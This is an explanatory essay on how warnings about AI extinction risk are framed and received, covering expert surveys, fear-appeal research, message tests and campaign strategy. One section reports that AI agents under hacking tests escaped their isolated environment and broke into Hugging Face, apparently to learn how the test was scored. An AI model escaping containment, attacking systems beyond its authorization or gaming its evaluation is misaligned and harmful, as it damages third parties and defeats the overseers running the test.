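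This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a range, but those experiments were about uncertain facts, such as the size of a population, not predictions. A range for the probability of extinction from AI would also be extremely wide. The middle 90% of researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk. Some readers may conclude from such a range that experts know nothing, which is partly true.

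The format of a number can also change how large it seems. The jelly bean experiment suggests that a ratio seems bigger when its top number is larger. But Stefania Pighin and colleagues found in 2011 that a medical risk seemed greater when written as "1 in X" than as an equivalent ratio with a larger top number. These results conflict, so a campaigner can't safely assume that "one in ten" is more or less frightening than "10 in 100".

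A number that people have just seen can pull their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65 and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. If a random number can do this, a headline that says "10%" may well influence people who have never thought about the risk from AI. A pollster's slider that starts at zero could pull answers down, since respondents have to drag it away from zero to report any risk. Two polls with different answer formats may therefore disagree even if public opinion hasn't changed.

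An expert's estimate may also reassure people. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks less likely but more severe than other kinds, and voters rated them as more likely than experts did. A voter who had guessed 20% might be relieved to hear an expert say 5%. The experts may not have been typical, because only 120 of the 8,000 contacted took part.

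Chatbots now also repeat the familiar 10% figure. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks it unlikely that they were making independent judgments. The researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much as the models' did, so someone who gets roughly 10% from several chatbots may wrongly believe that the experts agree.

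### What an honest figure states

To interpret a probability of catastrophe, a reader needs to know the event, the time span, any conditions, who made the estimate and how much other people's estimates differ. "AI has a 10% chance of wiping us out" gives only an event and a number, and if the number comes from AI Impacts' survey, it also misstates the event.

A fuller version might read: "In December 2024, about half of the AI researchers who answered a survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A quarter put it at 1% or less. The main question set no deadline." It should also mention that only about one in ten of those invited replied, and that some respondents may have assumed governments will step in, because AI Impacts set no conditions about regulation.

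A statement of one person's estimate is shorter and can fit in a standard post on X: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036 at over 10%. Other researchers' estimates run from near zero to 99%." It still doesn't include the conditions behind his estimate, and only Hubinger can say whether he assumes that governments will regulate AI.

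## Fear, the sense that action can help, and fatalism

A reader who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone still has to decide what to do about it. Psychologists who study frightening messages think that decision depends largely on efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce the threat and that one can take it. A reader who sees no such action may become fatalistic, believing that nothing anyone does will change the outcome.

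Public health campaigns face the same problem when they use frightening messages about smoking, cancer or HIV to try to change people's behaviour. Researchers call these messages fear appeals and have tested them since the 1950s.

### From threat to action or denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte combined several older theories into the extended parallel process model in 1992. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) describes the model as a sequence of two judgments.

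The reader first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If they find it trivial or improbable, they ignore the rest of the message. Otherwise they become afraid, and the fear makes them consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't include this information, they rely on experience and existing beliefs.

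Readers who think the recommended action would work, and that they can take it, try to control the danger, usually by taking that action. Readers who doubt either point try to control their fear instead. They may deny the threat ("it won't happen to me"), avoid thinking about it, or decide that somebody is trying to manipulate them.

In the model, the two parts of threat add together, as do the two parts of efficacy, but threat and efficacy multiply:

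motivation to act ≈ (severity + susceptibility) × (response efficacy + self-efficacy).

This is a rough summary, since nobody measures these quantities in common units. If efficacy is zero, a more frightening message doesn't encourage action. Treating threat as a sum is less convincing, because someone who is sure that AI can't cause extinction should feel no threat, however severe extinction would be, but the formula still gives them a high score for severity.

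According to the model, people can fail to act on an extinction warning for two reasons. Some find it implausible and never become afraid, while others become afraid and then push the thought away. A campaigner who sees only that nobody signed a petition can't tell which happened. Offering a remedy should help the second group but do little for the first.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. With an effect of this size, the average person who saw the frightening message scores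 higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

The table shows how the effect varied with the message. In this analysis, an efficacy statement is any statement assuring readers that the action works or that they can take it.

| Type of message | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
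| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |

Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one, which still worked on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear reliably backfired. They also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found almost no difference (d = −0.05). Making a moderately frightening message more frightening seems to add little, though the confidence interval (−0.34 to 0.24) doesn't rule out modest harm or benefit.

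Fear messages did backfire in some individual studies. In one, messages urging people with bulimia to seek help had a negative effect when they described seeking help as difficult (d = −0.60) and a large positive effect when they described it as easy (d = 1.40), though each figure comes from only 22 people. But in a study of exercise, with 40 women per comparison, the message without any efficacy statement had the largest effect (d = 1.42). Small studies can therefore be cited both for and against the claim that fear backfires.

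Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), the English original of the French article, helps explain why the argument has lasted so long. It covered more than a hundred articles and found that stronger fear correlated with both more acceptance of the advice (.14 for attitudes, .11 for intentions and .15 for behaviour) and more defensive reactions, such as denial and avoidance (.20). A health worker may be right that people turn away from a gruesome poster, but the poster may still persuade more people than a mild one would.

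Defensive reactions were also stronger when messages conveyed less efficacy, as the model predicts. But Allen and Witte found no sign that threat and efficacy strengthen each other's effects. Each made messages more persuasive on its own, so efficacy looks more like a useful addition than a requirement for fear to persuade.

### Which kind of reassurance helps

An efficacy statement can tell people that an action works or that they are capable of taking it, and most studies that tested such statements changed both at once. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) tried to separate the two in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they were capable of the action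 made no detectable difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without).

*Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review by critics of fear appeals, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about self-efficacy. It holds that people need information about how to cope more than information about the threat, and that confidence in their own ability matters most. The disagreement is hard to settle because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that had varied the two kinds of reassurance independently and measured intentions or behaviour. They mostly compared different studies, which also differed in other ways.

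Both sides agree that a message should say how the threat can be reduced. For AI, it seems sensible to address first whether the remedy works. Most people know they can sign a petition or phone a politician, but they have more reason to doubt that this would stop a company on another continent from building a dangerous system.

Findings about health may not apply to AI, however. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment and society, the category closest to AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger average effect of 0.24 for a similar category, but from just 13 samples. A woman can protect herself by having a mammogram, whereas someone who writes to a senator about AI depends on the senator, Congress and perhaps foreign governments to act.

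There are also fewer studies of behaviour than of intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal made no difference.

### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about their own death. In their view, a stark title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches the public's attention but then sets off psychological defences that lead most people to dismiss the message. They suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with such a message, and that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to.

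They base this on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, and people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else, such as watching television. All then judge an essay that praises their country and one that criticizes it. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

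A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues found that such reminders had an average effect of d = 0.82, which is very large for social psychology. Many Labs 4, a replication project with about 2,200 participants at 21 laboratories, found an effect of 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. According to the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, the project was meant to test whether replications go better when the original researchers help design them. The organizers couldn't answer that question because the effect didn't appear with or without the original researchers' help.

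Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested too few people. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports a reanalysis under many different rules for including data, most of which still gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people at 22 laboratories and confirmed one step in the theory, that reminders of death can bring death-related thoughts to mind. It is much less certain that people then become defensive.

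These replications tested whether thoughts of death make people more patriotic or more attached to their beliefs, not whether people reject a warning because it mentions death. Tannenbaum and colleagues have more direct evidence, because 89 of their 248 samples read messages that used the word "death". Terror management theory predicts that such messages should work better after a delay, once the first defences have passed, and that their success should depend on whether the advice helps or hurts the reader's self-esteem. The results supported neither prediction.

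The figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues do give slight support to Trippenbach and colleagues. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had a positive but smaller average effect (0.16, against 0.34 for the others). Tannenbaum and colleagues treat averages as different only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, and these two overlap slightly. That rule is strict, and a rough standard test on the published intervals gives p ≈ .02. But messages that mention death also tend to concern different topics, such as dangerous driving, so the mention of death may not be responsible for the difference.

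Trippenbach and colleagues give two other reasons for the weakness of extinction messages that don't depend on terror management theory. People underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic to them, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded in mobilizing the public because viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is plausible, but it implies that people can face mass death when they find it believable. An extinction message may do badly, as it did in their own message test, even if nobody is too frightened to listen.

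The collapse of the 0.82 is also a reason to be careful with the meta-analyses of fear appeals, many of which rely on small, old experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues and Bigsby and Albarracín both checked whether unpublished failures had distorted their averages and found little sign of it, but such checks can miss problems that a large new experiment would reveal.

### Gloom about the climate

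Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether frightening people makes them give up. The largest relevant experiment is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), in which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. Participants had to pick out numbers on a screen, and the researchers paid for trees to be planted when they completed the task.

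A gloomy text about the effects of climate change raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but people who read it did less of the tree-planting task.

Fatalism may not explain the lower effort. Participants may have been tired after reading the text, or may have felt that sharing a post was enough. Several other interventions also reduced tree planting, and none increased it, not even one that described successful collective action. This weakens the hope that a paragraph about efficacy will get people to work hard. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6%.

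Surveys can separate worry from fatalism more directly, by measuring both. Caroline Hickman and colleagues reported in 2021 that, of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Some of those who agreed may have meant that humanity is doomed unless it changes course, so the 56% may overstate how many were fatalistic.

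Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith found in a 2019 study of many countries that people who thought climate change couldn't be stopped were less likely to act against it and less willing to pay for such action. This fits the idea that fatalism discourages action in a way that worry alone doesn't. The study was a survey, though, so some people may have decided to do nothing first and adopted fatalism later as an excuse.

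### The people a remedy doesn't reach

A remedy can feel disappointing even when it works. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) is named for the false sense of ineffectiveness that people get from learning about others they can't help. The feeling is false because their help does the recipient just as much good.

In their first experiment, 94 Swedish students could donate up to 70 kronor they had just earned. They gave an average of 26.5 kronor when the appeal showed one child, but 20.2 when it showed two and said the money would go to one of them. In a later experiment, 543 Americans rated the "warm glow" they would expect from helping one child, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when they saw only that child, 50.8 when they also saw one child they couldn't help, and 47.1 when they saw six.

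This seems to happen because bad feelings about one thing affect feelings about others. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the six other children with unrelated unpleasant pictures, such as a shark, and the warm glow fell in much the same way. Neutral shapes did not reduce it.

A law that lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% may provoke a similar reaction, because its supporters have to mention the remaining 9%. The comparison is loose, since the children in these experiments were separate people with names and photographs, while the remaining 9% is a danger to the same people the law protects. The experiments also mostly measured expected feelings, not donations. But if the shark result applies here, a campaigner might do better to put the frightening material first and separate it from the request for help.

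### Fatalism and distrust

Fatalism about AI depends on how someone compares the probability of extinction if people act with the probability if they don't. A complete fatalist thinks the two are equal. Polls often ask how likely extinction is, but the answer doesn't show whether someone is a fatalist.

The table shows three imaginary people who all put the risk at 70% if governments do nothing. The last column shows the answer each would give a pollster who asked only for the overall probability.

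| | Risk if governments act | Chance that governments act | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Omar | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| Leila | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Tom is a fatalist about the outcome because he thinks regulation can't work. Omar thinks it would work very well but doesn't trust governments to try it. A pollster would hear almost the same number from both and might call them both fatalists. Someone who believes companies will build superintelligence whatever the law says could share Tom's view, if they doubt that any law could stop the companies, or Omar's, if they doubt only that governments will enforce one.

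A campaigner therefore needs to tell Tom and Omar different things. Tom needs a reason to think the proposed law would reduce the danger. Omar already believes it would, but needs a sign that politicians might pass it, such as a scheduled vote or an earlier treaty that governments kept. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not persuade either of them.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of distrust doesn't stop people from wanting action. In August 2024, about six in ten American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Nearly as many were more worried about regulation not going far enough than about it going too far, so some of those who doubted the government must also have wanted it to do more.

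In a five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people on lower incomes were more worried about AI. Other research shows that such people also trust institutions less. The survey team suggests that these people see AI as part of a system that already works against them, and that campaigners could mobilize them on that basis. This may be right, but people with this grievance could also stay at home on election day if they think all politicians serve the same companies.

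There is much less evidence on fatalism about AI itself than on worry. In a better survey, researchers would ask people for Tom's, Omar's and Leila's three numbers separately, then check who signs a petition or contacts a politician. Until they do this, nobody can say how much of the public's inaction on AI comes from fatalism and how much from disbelief, distrust or other priorities.

### One warning with and without a remedy

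Suppose that a campaign group writes the following leaflet:

> Companies are racing to build AI that is smarter than any human. Some of the people building it think it could kill everyone on Earth within ten years, and nobody knows how to control it.

A reader who believes this will be afraid and look for something to do. The leaflet suggests no action, so she relies on what she already thinks about technology companies and politicians. She may even conclude from "Nobody knows how to control it" that nothing can help. She might well share a post about AI risk and do nothing more. Similarly, the gloomy climate text made people more willing to share climate information but less willing to work at the tree-planting task.

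The group could keep those two sentences and add a remedy:

> Congress can reduce this danger. A Senate bill would stop companies from training the most powerful systems until independent inspectors confirm that the systems can be shut down. The Commerce Committee votes on 12 March. You can ask your senator to support the bill in a two-minute call.

The bill is invented. The description of the inspections gives Tom a reason to think the law might work, and the committee and date give Omar a named actor and a sign that it may act. The two-minute call is easy and happens once, and fear appeals tend to work better for single actions. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, the description of the inspections should have more effect than the promise of a short call.

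The longer leaflet is also easier to attack because nobody has shown that inspectors could recognize a dangerous superintelligence in time, whereas doctors can prove that a tetanus vaccine works. Saying that the bill "will keep us safe" would probably persuade more people than saying it "can reduce this danger", but the group would be claiming something it doesn't know.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* falls between the two leaflets. Because of the "if", the title doesn't tell readers they are doomed, and it implies a remedy. But it doesn't say who should stop superintelligence from being built, and "anyone" makes the task sound enormous, because one company or country that carries on is enough to kill everybody. A reader who thinks somebody is bound to build it will take the title to mean everyone dies.

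## Tests of extinction messages against messages about nearer harms

A campaigner who suspects that readers won't believe in extinction could drop it from the message, a more drastic change than adding a remedy, and warn instead about lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. Several groups have tested both kinds of warning on the public, with methods that vary a lot in quality.

### A contest between 18 messages

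Trippenbach and colleagues made the most direct comparison in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition.

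This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. If people rate messages one at a time, many of them give high marks to nearly everything, and the ratings hardly separate the messages. Picking the two extremes out of four forces a choice and is much easier than putting 18 messages in order. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (best picks − worst picks) / number of showings,

which runs from −1 to 1. A message that people neither favour nor dislike gets about a quarter of the best picks and a quarter of the worst picks whenever it appears, so it scores zero.

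The method gets a lot of data from a modest sample. Each message appeared about

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543

times, or a little over three times per respondent. That is plenty to show which of these 18 messages people preferred.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk had the lowest average score and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Since those weapons could also cause a catastrophe, the size of the disaster may not be what put people off the existential risk messages. Perhaps respondents could picture a weapon more easily than a superintelligence.

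Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can pull down the whole theme's average. Mental health did poorly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. The three messages about existential risk may not be the best possible ones, either.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action from the general public", but their test can't show this because it only compares messages with each other. In each question, respondents pick one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero whatever people think of them. Some theme would rank first and another last whether every message mobilized people or none did.

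A respondent who would never sign a petition about AI still has to pick a best message 15 times, and her picks count as much as those of someone who signs petitions every week. Researchers can partly fix this by also asking, after each set, whether any of the messages would lead the respondent to act. To find out whether a message affects people, they would have to show it to a randomly chosen group, show another group nothing, and compare the two.

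An average ranking can also hide a minority who respond strongly to a message. Suppose 10 people out of 100 rate the extinction message best and would volunteer because of it, while the other 90 rate it worst. All 100 rate the jobs message fairly good, but none would volunteer because of it. The jobs message would rank much higher on average, but the extinction message would recruit ten more volunteers.

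Messages about jobs may not lead to political action. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the danger from AI as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a randomized experiment from March 2024 in which Menon and Zhang told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was decades away. The experiment varied only the date, so it doesn't show that jobs are a weaker theme than extinction. But it suggests that moving a danger closer in time may not be enough to make people worry about it.

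*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication *Transformer*, cites a poll by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, as evidence that existential risk is last on the public's list of AI concerns "across every demographic". If this refers to the message test, it is wrong about the youngest adults and mistakes a ranking of messages for a ranking of worries. Someone can worry about extinction and still dislike the three messages about it.

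### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Many critics object instead that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, states a moderate version of this "distraction hypothesis". The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks the "outsized attention" paid to superintelligence undermines the regulation that today's models urgently need.

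Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read either five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or, in the control group, no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing quality would be the same across topics.

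The table shows the effects of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Scale | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
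| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

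The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 6% or 7% of the length of the five-point scale. The change is small, but people had read only a few lines of text. The effect was less certain on the ten-point scale.

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate risks, their effects on how people rate those risks should be negative. Most are positive, and in the first experiment the existential headlines clearly made people see AI as more capable of causing immediate harm as well. A frightening story about AI may simply make people think worse of AI in general.

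The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The 0.42-point fall narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and supporters of the distraction hypothesis could fairly cite it. But the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from that experiment's unadjusted p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. The two experiments differed in that half of the participants in the second were British and each participant in the second rated fewer statements.

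The article title *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* is a little too confident, but it is probably right about readers' opinions just after they read a headline. Respondents in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but would have about equal impact, which is strange if an existential harm is a catastrophe for humanity. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who gives mass unemployment a nine can rate extinction only one point higher.

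AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mainly about competition for institutions' attention and money, which these experiments didn't measure. A reader can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill this year has to choose. Newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited money. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, covered discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as the most powerful systems. Governments can therefore address both, though nobody knows what the order would have contained without the statement.

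### Before and after a warning

The earliest studies of extinction messages used a simpler design, in which people answered the same question before and after reading or watching a warning. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one with 500 American and Dutch participants, divided among ten surveys. Each survey used a news article or a video, including one of Stephen Hawking on CNN. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

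The Observatory also found that an average of 40% of people added AI to their list of the three most likely causes of extinction or moved it up the list. But it counted anyone who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so a warning could only appear to have worked or done nothing. If people had changed their answers at random, some would still have been counted as successes.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more articles and videos on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, in which he demands that the world shut down advanced AI development, raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. A milder article in the same magazine raised it by about four. But Yudkowsky's article raised concern no more than the milder one did (1.3 points each on a scale from 0 to 10),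 and with only 50 readers per article, the difference in the estimates may be due to chance.

Items from Fox News raised concern the least. The Observatory suggests this was because fewer participants trusted Fox (around 58%) than outlets such as CNN and *The Economist* (more than 80%). That is possible, but the Fox items also differed in content from the others. To separate the effect of the outlet from that of the message, researchers would have to show people the same article under different logos.

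These studies had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within a few minutes can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. The Observatory also didn't check how long the changes lasted. The studies are mainly of historical interest, as they were among the first to show that ordinary people will raise their estimates after a warning instead of dismissing it as science fiction.

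The Harvard event in March 2026 had the same design but a much longer message. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, then took audience questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares asked attendees to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after.

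Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the rise in their median estimate from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range, from 40–60% to the next one up. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

Newcomers changed their minds the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The experts hadn't started with higher estimates than everyone else, so they had as much room to raise them. They had probably heard the arguments before, and Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could also give more weight to the objections.

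These people chose to attend, so their answers are weak evidence about the public. About half of those present are missing from the matched sample, and people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just listened to for an hour, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The event is still weak evidence against the idea that people can't bear to engage with extinction, because hardly anyone in the room moved away from it. It is not evidence that extinction works better than a theme such as jobs, since nobody heard a talk about jobs.

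### The Hugging Face break-in as a message

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack.

Engagious, an American research firm, happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time. It held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes both rounds.

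In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals.

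This fits the idea that people fail to act on extinction warnings because they find them implausible, not because they are too frightened to listen. It also suggests a weakness in appeals to authority, since a conservative who distrusts technology executives has little reason to believe their warnings about their own products and may suspect them of advertising.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, however, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better, and added an admission that the risk sounds like science fiction. Participants in August may also have seen more alarming news about AI than those in July. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or their dial scores, so it's hard to say how large the "sizable persuasive effect" was.

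The summer's incidents also seem to have reached the public outside the focus groups. In *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that they helped raise the share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction, from 24% in December 2025 to 34%.

The break-in shows that AI agents can escape a test environment and attack a company nobody told them to attack. But nobody died, and METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. A campaigner can therefore fairly say that AI agents have already broken out and hacked a company, but not that AI has already tried to take over. The story may also have less effect once most people have heard it.

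Engagious recommends combining themes rather than choosing one. Its script began with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, moved to the break-in and then catastrophe, and ended with specific laws. This order seems sensible, and the script gives listeners a remedy, which generally makes frightening messages more effective. But Engagious didn't report testing the parts in another order or leaving any out, so we can't tell how much the opening on jobs and children contributed.

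Participants in the July groups supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaigner who wants only these policies may not need to talk about extinction.

### Building support or stating the belief

Trippenbach and colleagues want even campaigners who worry most about extinction to begin with jobs and children. They think that AI must become a higher public priority before politicians will stand up to the industry, and that laws written in response to smaller harms can later help against larger ones. For example, a scandal about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

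Others make the same case more bluntly. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, told Transformer that existential risk is his main concern but that campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres have a common cause, a small group of unaccountable billionaires. He doubts that talk of extinction will bring hundreds of people to a protest. A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026, where Soares spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

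Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this approach could backfire. A movement about everything people dislike about AI may give up its demands on extinction risk first when bargaining starts. Demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and Leicht fears that a badly run popular movement would damage the experts' credibility.

The laws that each message leads to are at the heart of the disagreement. The table gives some examples.

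| Possible law | Nearer harm it addresses | Effect on the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for people who lose their jobs | Unemployment | None |
| Age limits on chatbots | Harm to children | None |
| Safety tests before release | Many | Some, if the tests look for dangerous capabilities and companies can't ignore the results |
| Liability for damage | Many | Uncertain, since nobody could sue after extinction |
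| A worldwide halt to the most advanced AI | Few directly | Large, if countries obey it |

Safety tests are the best example for Trippenbach and colleagues, but even their usefulness depends on what they check and when they are run. A test that checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A test before release comes too late if the system is already dangerous while the company is using it internally. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about nearer harms could get no further than measures such as age limits, and that these might even calm the public without making anyone much safer.

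The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it believes nothing less will prevent extinction. MIRI (2024) explains why it won't soften its message, and describes its approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it". It expects ordinary political bargaining to reduce any law to a useless compromise unless politicians truly understand that they and their children could die. When several people advised it to be more diplomatic, MIRI replied that plenty of other groups were already doing that, that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that "nothing but the full unvarnished message will motivate the action that is required".

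Soares adds in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that a mild demand makes a grave warning harder to believe. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. If its supporters really thought everyone was going to die, he asks, "why would they be putting forth a bill that asks for annual reporting requirements?" He thinks politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry and opposed it on the usual grounds.

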